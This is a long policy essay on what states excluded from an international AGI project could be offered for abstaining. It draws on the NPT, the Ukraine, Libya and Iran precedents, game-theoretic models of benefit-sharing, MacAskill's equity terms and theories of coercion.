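Anyone who wants to copy the NPT should also ask how much the treaty itself limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary but hardly keeps anyone out. France, China and several countries with active weapons programs had not joined. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb. Since then, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built one, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

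Asterisk gives four main reasons why more states did not build nuclear weapons. The superpowers protected allies that went without them. Nuclear exporters tightened their controls. Sanctions and the threat of military force made a weapons program riskier. And many governments came to see the bomb as something a respectable country doesn't have, partly because of the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

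*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin 2015) puts the United States at the center of this history. The United States used treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it pressured friends as well as enemies. In a later book chapter, Gavin calls American efforts a key factor, and perhaps the main one, in limiting that spread. He also thinks superpower collusion undermines the usual story of a "grand bargain", in which other states gave up the bomb in return for disarmament and civilian technology.

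CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has built a bomb while subject to the NPT and its inspections. The treaty's defenders argue that inspections give governments better information about their neighbors and make cheating riskier. Statistical studies differ on the size of the treaty's effect, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The effect is hard to measure because governments that don't want a bomb are also the most likely to sign. The treaty probably helped most where a state already felt safe enough to do without nuclear weapons.

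Protection would be the hardest part of the nuclear arrangement to reproduce for AGI. Japan could go without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend it against the Soviet Union and China. Indonesia would want protection from the AGI project itself, and if no other power had comparable AI, only the project could offer it. The project's promise of restraint would be worth something, but much less than a promise of help from an equally strong rival.

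The norm would be weaker too. Most people have no use for a nuclear bomb, but they might want AGI to cure their diseases, and no AI disaster has yet affected public opinion as Hiroshima did. But pressure could work better than it did in the nuclear case, because so few countries make advanced chips. An AGI treaty might therefore keep its members mainly by coercion, even if its text looked like a fair exchange.

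### Which of the NPT complaints apply

The complaint about unequal permission also applies to AGI, but its strength depends on how development is centralized. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, any state could in principle qualify, so Vietnam would have less reason to object to the rule than to the people who judge whether it qualifies. A single project would be more unequal than the NPT because only one group could build AGI. That inequality doesn't mean Vietnam should build AGI too. Nye argues that accepting a risk doesn't entitle a state to impose it on others, which applies equally to Vietnam and the project.

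Selective enforcement would probably be a worse problem for AGI than it is under the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that great powers tend to overlook violations by their friends, and that companies in powerful countries press for exceptions to reach more customers. The NPT at least relies on an inspection agency with members from every region. If US allies alone certified other countries' AI rules, they could approve a rich customer with lax rules while rejecting a poor country that had strict rules but criticized them. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger without letting anyone build AGI unsafely.

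With AGI, the complaint about narrower access to technology would grow the most. South Korea resented going without a uranium enrichment plant, but it could still generate electricity and build a modern economy. Restrictions on AGI could affect every industry, and exporters would have a reason to tighten them each time the models became more capable. Because the same system has both peaceful and dangerous uses, an importing state's good behavior would not fully remove that reason.

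Of the complaints made about the NPT, only the one about unkept disarmament promises does not carry over to AGI, because nobody has promised to give up AGI. Excluded states therefore could not accuse the project of breaking a promise, but the project also could not defend the inequality as temporary, which weakens its moral position. The NPT's members had their best chance to insist on a disarmament timetable in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely without one. States that want a timetable for ending the inequality over AGI would have to get it into the treaty before they sign.

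## What would excluded states be offered for giving up AGI development?

Most proposals would offer states cheap AI services, money and promises of security in return for giving up frontier AI development. These abstention bargains would partly meet the claim to a share of AGI's benefits, but would do less for the claim to security and very little for the claims to build AGI or have a say in it. MacAskill's plan has the most detailed terms. If his project earned $1 trillion a year, abstaining countries would receive about $13 a year per inhabitant on average.

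### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of benefit. A leading state or company could share the resources for building AI, such as chips, training for engineers, data and knowledge of training methods. It could give access to finished systems, either remotely or by releasing a model's weights. Or it could share the money AI earns, through company profits or taxes.

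The researchers also distinguish three motives for sharing. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. The second is the leading states' own interests, such as persuading others to accept safety rules or keeping them away from a rival's technology. The third is "technological self-determination", a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own people "without undue external influence or control".

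This definition covers parts of three claims. Developing technology belongs to the claim to build, and freedom from outside control to the claim to security. Regulating AI at home is a limited kind of say, because it gives a state no influence over a project abroad. The benefits serve the four claims roughly as follows:

| Benefit | Build | Say | Share | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Yes, up to any agreed limit | No vote, but more expertise | Yes | Some, through less dependence |
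| Remote access to a model | No | No | Yes | None, and it may add to dependence |
| A copy of an open-weight model | Only to adapt it | No | Yes | Some, since nobody can take it back |
| Money | Only if exporters will sell chips | No | Yes | Little |

Cash is the most flexible benefit, since Kenya could spend it on clinics, roads or computers. But Kenya couldn't use it to buy a vote in the project or chips that exporters refuse to sell. Clare, Manning and Dennis acknowledge that sharing money may not address concerns about self-determination.

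Restricted access can work against self-determination. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could plan around a promised benefit and end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdrew it. They also list conditions that could stop a country from building its own abilities, including a ban on developing competing models. In an abstention bargain, the country accepts this ban in exchange for the benefits, so the bargain can support technological self-determination only below the frontier, for instance by helping Kenya train smaller models in Swahili.

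Resources would do the most for self-determination but are the hardest to share. Chips are of little use without engineers, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Remote access is also limited, since only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Some advocates of sharing AI want sharing to replace other countries' own development. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, advises Washington to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute", computing power that other countries could use to train frontier models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with countries left out of current AI development, but their *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* also includes non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

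### Why a leader would share and a rival would stop

A trade of benefits for restraint works only if both sides prefer it to a race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study when this is the case. Their model is a game between a leader and a laggard, both of which may eventually reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that plays the part of AGI. Each round goes like this:

1. Each side decides whether to pay for research.
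2. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough. Research may also cause an accident that harms both sides.
3. The side that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Knowledge is profitable, especially if the other side lacks it. Whoever makes the breakthrough gains in every later round, while the other side loses.

The leader and the laggard can avoid a race with a simple deal. The laggard does no research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

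The laggard stops its own research and in return gets a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested. The leader is then certain to make the breakthrough first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but saves the cost of research, which can be a good trade if it would probably have lost anyway.

A deal often requires the laggard to be close enough to threaten the leader but far enough behind to prefer the deal to racing. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each round of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone would need 25 rounds on average. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share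 because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat.

This result is discouraging for most excluded states, because a country too far behind to gain from racing will stay out whether or not anyone pays it. China may be close enough to the United States to be worth paying, but Nigeria isn't. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge that their model doesn't measure effects on third parties, so a deal that suited the United States and China could still be bad for Nigeria.

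However, weak states can benefit from terms that stronger ones obtain. Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers added help with civilian nuclear technology to the NPT partly because some of the states objecting to the draft were capable of building a bomb. The final text offered the same help to members that posed no such threat. (Dane Swango, a historian they cite, doubts that the treaty was really a trade of this kind, since the United States also helped countries outside it.)

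A country can also bargain with access to its market instead of a threat to build AGI. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest that India could use its market, then OpenAI's second largest, to demand better terms for itself and other countries. They think benefit-sharing might otherwise reinforce American and Chinese power.

### Cheating and the trouble with cash

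The deal doesn't require perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard could take the shared technology and still try to win, but it would have to pay for the research, and an accident would expose it. Cheating may not be worth it when the breakthrough is far off, or when accidents are likely or damaging.

In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule, and a missed delivery ends the deal. An unlucky leader might have nothing new to hand over and appear to be cheating, but in some cases both sides would still accept the arrangement. In practice, monitoring would probably be better than in these versions, because large-scale cheating requires hiring and purchases that others can see.

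Cash raises a different problem, because the payer has less reason to keep paying over time. Suppose the United States pays China $10 billion a year not to pursue AGI. The American lead grows each year, and once China can no longer catch up, Washington can stop paying. China foresees this and plans to restart its research just before then. Washington foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier. If both sides keep reasoning backward in this way, they never make the deal.

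Sharing technology lets the laggard keep up, so it can always resume the race. Stafford and Trager find that when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off, sharing works and cash fails. In some other cases, only cash works. They also mention remote access as a way to compensate the laggard without sharing the knowledge behind the technology. MacAskill's plan would give abstaining states remote access and profits, neither of which would preserve their ability to resume development.

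In the model, the leader doesn't share the final breakthrough, and the laggard has no further moves after it. The laggard keeps the older technology but suffers a penalty for having lost. Real excluded states would want benefits after AGI arrived, when threatening to resume the race might no longer help them.

### Chips for Peace and the AI windfall

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain in which members give up less. They would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and together prevent outsiders from developing high-risk systems. O'Keefe thinks this would work best if private companies did most of the development. Under such an agreement, Brazil would give up lax regulation but could still host a frontier developer that met the common safety standards.

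Poorer members could choose from subsidized access to frontier models, help adapting them, computing power to run them, training, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead in defining the benefits and to help shape the whole agreement from the beginning. One reason to be generous is that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models. O'Keefe also warns against benefits that a state could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips and model weights. This advice conflicts with Stafford and Trager's solution, which works because the laggard stays strong enough to resume the race. Benefits that the supplier can easily take back are safer for the supplier but leave the recipient with less leverage.

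*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) looks at what the United States could offer to strengthen a safety coalition or secure its own lead. The suggestions include money, disaster insurance, military protection, seats on ethics working groups, and AI models one to three generations behind the best. The United States could limit how fast these models ran, monitor their use, or withdraw them.

Justen distinguishes this "benefit-sharing" from "power-sharing", which changes the balance of power. Giving another state model weights or a veto over deployment would be power-sharing. Justen thinks the United States might have to share power to persuade a state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI program. China, for example, could worry that Washington would break the deal and leave it with nothing.

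Few excluded states have such a program to give up, so on this reasoning they would mostly get ordinary benefits. But as Justen points out, a government that expected a reward for slowing down might first speed up to improve its bargaining position. Paying every abstaining state by the same formula would avoid much of this problem, because a state such as India couldn't raise its payment by starting a bigger program.

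Dennis and colleagues describe an older proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's output. The clause sets no conditions for recipients, so a state such as Kenya could accept the money and still try to build AGI. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns on a similar principle, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap.

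### MacAskill's terms for abstaining states

Under MacAskill's plan, a state stays "in good standing" if it verifiably hasn't tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission and refrains from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. The limit is about 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, so a state such as Brazil could still train useful models, although the project could change the limit later.

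Access to chips might be a tighter constraint than access to models. The draft treaty published by Forethought lists the right to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or better, only among the extra benefits for members. So Brazil would apparently have trouble running a large open-weight model on its own computers, even if it were allowed to download one.

In return for abstaining, Brazil would get:

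- restricted remote access to the project's models
- the right to trade in AI-related products
- a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty
- a share of the project's equity
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, which the draft doesn't define.

The main proposal describes the remote access as cheap. The draft treaty offers less, because it only lets abstaining states buy access to models that the project has chosen to make available. Brazil, for example, could give up AGI development and still not get access to the best model.

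Brazil already has some of what the plan offers. It can trade in AI products, and the UN Charter forbids members to use force against it. The promise about sovereignty could still be useful if it also covered secret sabotage or political manipulation, where the law is less clear. A state that refused to give up AGI development would lose AI-related trade and, on a literal reading of the plan, the sovereignty promise too.

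Under MacAskill's plan, the founding states would have much stronger protection than a promise if the United States tried to seize control. The leaders of each founding state would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that using the weights would require two thirds of those states to agree.

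Brazil has at least as much reason as the Netherlands to worry about such a seizure, but it would get neither a switch nor part of the weights. Giving it a switch would protect it much more than the promise alone, and would be power-sharing in Justen's sense. But each additional switch would let another government stop the project for bad reasons.

### What the equity would pay

The plan divides half of the 10% of equity for countries in good standing equally between them, and the other half according to population. If there are N eligible countries, the share for each is:

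5% ÷ N + 5% × (its population ÷ the population of all eligible countries)

Suppose, for example, that the project makes $1 trillion in profit each year and pays all of it out to its owners. If every country except the nine founders shares the 10%, about 185 countries with 7.5 billion people split $100 billion a year. Each country receives $270 million from the half divided equally and about $6.67 per inhabitant from the half divided by population.

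The table assumes populations of 240 million for Nigeria, 10,000 for Tuvalu and 347 million for the United States. The table's figure for the United States comes from the country's separate 52% stake.

| | Equal part | Population part | Total per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $270 million | $1.6 billion | $1.87 billion | $8 |
| Tuvalu | $270 million | $67,000 | $270 million | $27,000 |
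| All 185 countries | $50 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | $13 |
| United States | – | – | $520 billion | $1,500 |

Tuvalu does very well because half the pool is split equally among countries, regardless of population. If the whole pool were divided by population, any country with more than about 40 million people would receive more, and Nigeria would get $3.2 billion. The half-equal formula also ignores poverty. It would give Switzerland, with about 9 million people, around $37 per person, more than four times Nigeria's amount per person.

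It isn't entirely clear who would share the 10%. The main proposal lists equity among the benefits for non-members in good standing. But the treaty appendix reserves the 10% for "all countries that are in good standing" and gives members the non-members' benefits in addition to their own. On that reading, the founders would also share the pool. About 194 countries with 8.26 billion people would be eligible, and the founders would take roughly $7 billion of the $100 billion. Nigeria's payment would fall to about $1.71 billion, while the United States would gain $2.4 billion on top of its $520 billion.

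The bigger inequality is between the American stake and everyone else's. Per person, the United States would receive nearly 200 times as much as Nigeria. But it would pay for its stake, while abstaining states would apparently get theirs free.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that amount and all investors paid the same price for their equity, the American contribution would be about $580 billion, or $1,700 per person. Profits at the assumed rate would repay it in a little over a year, although later training runs would need more money.

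For governments, $100 billion a year would be a lot of money. It is 33 times the target for the UN fund described in Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). It would mean much less to individuals. The average payment would be $13, less than the $20 that a month of ChatGPT Plus cost in January 2025.

The equity might not make up for the damage AGI did to a country's economy. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could take away many poorer countries' advantage in labor-intensive work. The Philippines, for example, earns more than $30 billion a year from call centers and other outsourced services, much of which AGI could presumably do. It would receive about $1 billion under MacAskill's plan. Cheap access to AGI might be worth far more than the equity, but Filipinos would need new sources of income to benefit fully from it.

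The assumed profit of $1 trillion could be much too low. At $10 trillion, the average payment would be about $130 per person. But the project might spend its profits on larger training runs instead of paying them out. The draft treaty also lets members vote to transfer the project's intellectual property to private companies, which could then earn much of the profit themselves. To protect their income, abstaining states would also need a claim on those companies' profits.

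Government stakes in AI companies are plausible. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), Sam Altman has discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, worth about $43 billion. But that stake would benefit Americans, and an excluded state would need a legal right to a stake of its own.

Under MacAskill's draft, that right might not last long. The treaty is an interim arrangement, and its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. An abstaining state could therefore give up years of AGI development and then be guaranteed profits for only five years.

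## Would excluded states accept freely, and would the promises be kept?

Many excluded states would probably sign under pressure, and the promises made to them would weaken at about the time AGI arrived. MacAskill's plan would cut a state that keeps training frontier models out of all AI-related trade, so a state that agreed not to train them would be responding partly to a threat. Once the project had AGI, it would need other states much less and have less reason to keep paying them. Most of the plan's safeguards protect the founding members from the United States and protect outsiders only indirectly.

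### Offers and threats

Economic pressure probably doesn't make a treaty void in law, but a state that signs because of it may not be agreeing freely. Philosophers usually begin by distinguishing offers from threats. An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they agree, and a threat is a proposal to make them worse off if they refuse. "Better" and "worse" are relative to a baseline. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines in 1969: what would normally happen, and what morally ought to happen.

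In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is a normal day, but a threat if the baseline is how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick thinks the right baseline is the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer to be treated as he ought to be, so the proposal is a threat.

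Suppose the project asks Brazil to abstain on MacAskill's terms. The package mixes offers and threats:

| What Brazil loses if it refuses | Compared with its position today | Compared with what others owe it |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the profits | Offer | Offer, unless the project owes Brazil compensation for risk |
| Remote access to the project's models | Offer, if they are better than what Brazil can already buy | Offer, unless Brazil has a right to share in them |
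| Trade in AI products | Threat | Disputed |
| A promise not to violate its sovereignty | Implied threat | Implied threat |

The promise about sovereignty is the clearest problem. Brazil already has a right to have other states respect its sovereignty, and withholding the promise from states that refuse to abstain suggests that the project might not respect theirs. *Just Bargains* includes a similar example from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, as described by Gauthier, in which a lifeguard agrees to rescue a drowning swimmer only in return for a large payment. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning, but was entitled to be rescued without paying.

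Trade is harder to classify, because exporters are usually free to stop selling. A defender of the project could say that AI trade is a privilege and that the project merely offers to continue it. On Nozick's view this is still a threat, because the proposal is judged against the baseline Brazil would prefer, which is one where it can trade.

What counts as normal can also change. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease them in return for an agreement that mainly preserves its own lead. After five years of such controls, an offer of chips might look generous even though the state making it had caused the shortage.

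Another philosopher, David Zimmerman, argues that even a genuine offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from getting something better. Kiener gives the example of someone who offers a worker a badly paid job while stopping the worker from finding a job elsewhere. If Belfield's partnership bought all the newest chips and then offered Brazil cheap remote access, Brazil could complain that it was being coerced in the same way.

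Joel Feinberg's view is broader. He thinks an offer is coercive if the recipient's only alternative is unacceptable, whoever caused it. This seems too broad for AGI, because almost any useful offer to a desperately poor country would count as coercive, including a generous one.

According to Wertheimer, one party coerces another only if it leaves the other no reasonable choice and proposes to violate the other's rights, or fail in a duty to them, if they refuse. He gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient with gangrene to choose between amputation and death. The patient has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon isn't coercing them because only the first condition is met. A country that depended on imported AI could easily be left with no reasonable choice, but whether it was being coerced would also depend on what other states owed it.

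A defender of the project could argue that, like the surgeon, it offers Brazil the only safe way through a dangerous period. Gauthier's criticism of Wertheimer suggests the reply that gangrene is a physical fact, whereas people often lack alternatives because of social arrangements that someone could change. Brazil lacks frontier chips partly because a few governments control who may buy them. Gauthier also argues that accepting bargains made under unjust conditions can make those conditions worse. For example, if India agreed to stop developing frontier models, Bangladesh would have one fewer possible supplier and a weaker position when the project approached it.

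A coercive proposal isn't necessarily wrong. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun or be shot, which is legitimate even though some theories count it as coercion. If a Brazilian AGI program would endanger everyone, threatening Brazil's AI trade might be legitimate too. But Brazil's signature would then not be evidence that the terms were fair, and the danger would justify only the pressure needed to stop the program, not pressure to accept a poor share of the profits.

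Brazil's consent would also mean more if Brazil had helped write the terms. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that the G7 countries had taken part in all seven and 118 countries in none.

### Why the reasons to pay would fade

Even a state that signed willingly would have to worry about what happened afterward. The problem, which economists call a commitment problem, develops as follows:

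1. Before AGI, the United States needs other states not to race. It also needs Dutch chipmaking machines, foreign engineers and foreign customers.
2. To get these things, it promises other states profits, access to AI and respect for their sovereignty.
3. Once the project has AGI, it can replace the engineers, make more of what it used to buy, and move so far ahead that latecomers no longer threaten it.
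4. Keeping the promises then costs the project something and gains it little.
5. Other states foresee this, so they discount the promises or demand something before they sign.

Step 3 would happen gradually. AGI could replace engineers almost immediately, but somebody would still have to build and test the factories for chipmaking machines, so the Netherlands might keep its leverage for several years. The project would also still want others not to steal its model weights or attack its data centers, which Forethought gives as a reason to make sure that outsiders benefit. But Kenya supplies little that the project needs, so it would depend mostly on the project's goodwill from the beginning.

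A project that had become immensely rich could keep its promises at very little cost, so goodwill might be enough to make it do so. But rich countries often break promises they could easily afford to keep. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that in 2023. They think this record would make potential recipients skeptical of promises about AI.

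A government might also keep its word to protect its reputation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty in which NATO members and China limit their own AI development. If the parties can't switch off each other's AI, Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply. But reputation is especially valuable when states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, and Finke is unsure whether they would.

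The risk of broken promises is greater in an abstention bargain than in Finke's treaty. Before cheating on the treaty, the United States would have to consider how China might respond. If it stopped paying Kenya to abstain, it might only have to worry about looking dishonest. That could still matter to it, especially if it wanted Japan and Germany to trust it on other issues.

Leaving a treaty openly is often easier than cheating. Finke surveys comparable agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that most specify how a dissatisfied party may leave. The United States used such clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Paris climate agreement twice.

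Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A party could withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is short because developers have built a frontier data center in about four months, and Finke wants the parties to have time to stay ahead of a newcomer. If an abstention treaty used the same notice period and the United States withdrew, Ghana would have four months to replace the AGI its hospitals relied on, which is much better than the single evening in June 2026 but not long enough to train doctors.

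The United States could hardly claim that AGI was an unforeseen change that released it from the treaty. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes, generally does not let states leave a treaty over changes they foresaw, and the parties to a treaty about AGI would plainly have foreseen AGI. But the United States could still leave through a withdrawal clause, if the treaty had one.

MacAskill's interim terms would also expire within five years of AGI, when outsiders would have the least to bargain with.

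### Ukraine's assurances

Ukraine is the best-known example of a country that gave up weapons in return for promises. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. In December 1994 it joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and Russia, Britain and the United States gave it written assurances. The text is in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). The three promised to:

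- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and borders
- refrain from using or threatening force against it
- refrain from economic coercion intended to make it serve their interests
- ask the Security Council to help if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons
- not use nuclear weapons against it, with an exception for attacks it made alongside a nuclear power
- consult if a question arose about these commitments.

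Each of the first five commitments in the Budapest Memorandum begins with "reaffirm", because Britain, the United States and Russia were mostly repeating commitments they had already made elsewhere. None of the six obliged Britain or the United States to fight for Ukraine. The English text offered "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian texts used a word meaning "guarantees". According to *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026), the American diplomat Steven Pifer had instructions to get both delegations to accept the English meaning on the record. When the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word, the Americans said they would not send troops but would "do things", which the two sides never discussed in detail.

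Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and its foreign minister declined to attend a planned consultation in Paris. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. The United States and Britain have sent Ukraine weapons and money, but the Budapest Memorandum did not require them to. On 5 December 2026, Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum for the United States, wrote that Ukraine had kept its side and had every right to expect the others to keep theirs, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

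Keeping its nuclear weapons might not have saved Ukraine. Pifer points out that most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia, that replacing it would have been hugely expensive, and that NATO and the European Union would probably have avoided close ties with Ukraine. An excluded state that gave up AGI might likewise be giving up something it could not have made work.

Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre that he had trusted Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. Any AGI bargain would have the same serious problem, since the American government that signed it might be out of office before AGI arrived.

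An abstaining state would get a weaker promise than Ukraine did in one respect, because the memorandum ruled out economic coercion, while the sovereignty promise in MacAskill's draft covers only the use of AI or the capabilities it produces. The state might also have nobody to turn to if it were attacked, as Ukraine could turn to the West for weapons when Russia attacked.

Ukraine is now negotiating new guarantees, and Kuchma wants them to specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". An abstention treaty could likewise name the penalty for each breach and the state that must impose it, but this would help only if the enforcing states had some power over the project.

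Russia attacked Ukraine despite the assurances it gave in 1994, but Kazakhstan received very similar assurances on the same day, and none of the three states that gave them has attacked it.

### Libya and Iran

Libya had much less to give up. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Qaddafi's government announced that it would abandon its chemical weapons and its secret nuclear program. The program was far from producing a bomb, and much of its enrichment equipment was still in boxes. In return, Libya expected an end to its isolation, but no treaty guaranteed its security.

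The United States largely kept the economic part of the bargain, lifting most sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006. But when Qaddafi tried to crush an uprising in 2011, the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO bombed his army. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October. North Korea's government publicly concluded that Libya should not have disarmed.

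Libya resembles most excluded states more closely than Ukraine does, because it gave up a program that might never have succeeded. Its case suggests that such a state may get economic benefits but should not expect protection that nobody has promised. Libya is a poor example of betrayal, however. The NATO campaign helped Libyans who were rebelling against Qaddafi, and a promise never to act against him would have protected a dictator at their expense. An AGI project should be careful about making similar promises to governments that oppress their people.

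Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement is the closest precedent for an abstention bargain, because Iran accepted limits on a technology with civilian uses in return for economic benefits. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges for enriching uranium, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, and accepted intrusive inspections. The United States, the European Union, and the United Nations lifted sanctions related to Iran's nuclear program.

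President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The European parties stayed in, but most of their companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. The other governments' promises therefore did little for Iran once the most powerful government broke its own. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites.

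The 2015 Iran nuclear deal guarded much better against Iranian cheating than against American withdrawal. If Iran broke the limits, another party could restore UN sanctions through a procedure that Russia and China could not veto. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025. If the United States left, Iran's main remedy was to resume its nuclear work.

Iran had that remedy because it had kept some centrifuges and its scientists' knowledge. A country that had abstained from frontier AI for years would be in Iran's position without Iran's ability to restart. Iran's critics can fairly argue that the other parties had good reason to want quick penalties because Iran had hidden nuclear work in the past. There could be equally good reason to want them for a state suspected of secret training, but that doesn't explain why the other side should be able to leave without penalty.

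### Whom the safeguards protect

In addition to making promises, MacAskill's plan would give states equity, spread the data centers across countries, let several governments shut them down, and split the model weights among the founders. The equity is the only one of these measures that outsiders would directly receive.

Equity gives abstaining states a claim on profits but no way to defend it. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so members could abolish the outsiders' 10% if enough of them agreed. It would be safer to put money into an independent fund before AGI is developed. Even a rich project might hesitate to seize the fund openly, whereas it could quietly pay a smaller dividend.

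Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If an American president seized the American half, the other founders would still hold the rest. This would deter a seizure only if they could run the model without American help and the American half wasn't enough to dominate them. Brazil would host none of the computing power. A data center there would give Brazil something to withhold in a dispute, but it would also create the risk of a Brazilian seizure.

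An off switch that sends a signal to stop may fail if soldiers have cut the cable. Cryptographic approval keys would be more robust, because the chips would stop by default when a state withheld its key. Finke hopes states will build such a system but doesn't assume they will.

Splitting the weights works on a similar principle, since the United States could not unlock the model without five other founders. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half the chips would be on American soil, so the hardware would also have to stop anyone from copying the decrypted weights. And if the contractors were American companies, their staff could probably use what they had learned to train a replacement.

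These measures would help Brazil if the Netherlands used them to prevent an American takeover. But if the founders all agreed to cut Brazil's profits or restrict its access, none of them would use its switch.

Giving outsiders part of the key would change this. For example, the project could divide the encryption key into 12 parts, nine for the founders and one each for regional bodies in Africa, Asia and Latin America. If unlocking the weights took eight parts, the three regional bodies could block it with the help of two founders. If it took ten, they could block it alone. Either way, they could not use the model without most of the founders. But a higher threshold makes deadlock more likely, including when the project needs to act quickly for safety.

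### Leverage before AGI

Excluded states could refuse to sign, or threaten to refuse unless they get better terms. Forethought lists ways other countries could press the United States to share control. They could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, stop their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival program. It also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and war, most of which would be illegal and any of which could be catastrophic.

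The countries that could make the strongest peaceful threats are mainly ones that MacAskill would already make founders, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwan is the main exception. It would not be a founder, and it makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but it could not easily withhold them because it depends on American support against China. India has a very large market and many AI engineers, but banning them from working for American projects would hurt the engineers and be hard to enforce on those already living in California.

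MacAskill thinks these threats might work even if they weren't very credible, because his plan requires little of the United States, which would still control most decisions. By the same reasoning, outsiders' weaker leverage might be enough for modest demands, such as seeing safety test results before deployment or holding a few of the encryption keys, but it is unlikely to win them half the votes.

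Excluded states could benefit from acting together, as MacAskill suggests a small group of democracies do by agreeing among themselves before they approach Washington. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria have about 2.2 billion people, nearly three times as many as the nine founders. Staying together would be difficult, because the United States could offer Brazil, for example, a better deal to leave. The competition for "trusted partner" status after the June 2026 cutoff shows how tempting such an offer could be. The four could agree that none of them would sign until all did, and that any better terms offered to one would apply to the rest. This agreement would have its own commitment problem, but a smaller one, because the four would expect to keep dealing with each other.

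Building a frontier model is a much less realistic alternative. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which is more than a tenth of the four countries' combined annual output. They would also need exporters to sell them the chips. But MacAskill thinks other democracies could build a rival "Airbus for AGI", named after Europe's joint aircraft maker, if AGI takes longer to arrive. He also suggests a cheaper plan, in which they would buy as many chips as possible and agree to use them only in an international project. Either plan would have to start before exporters tightened their controls.

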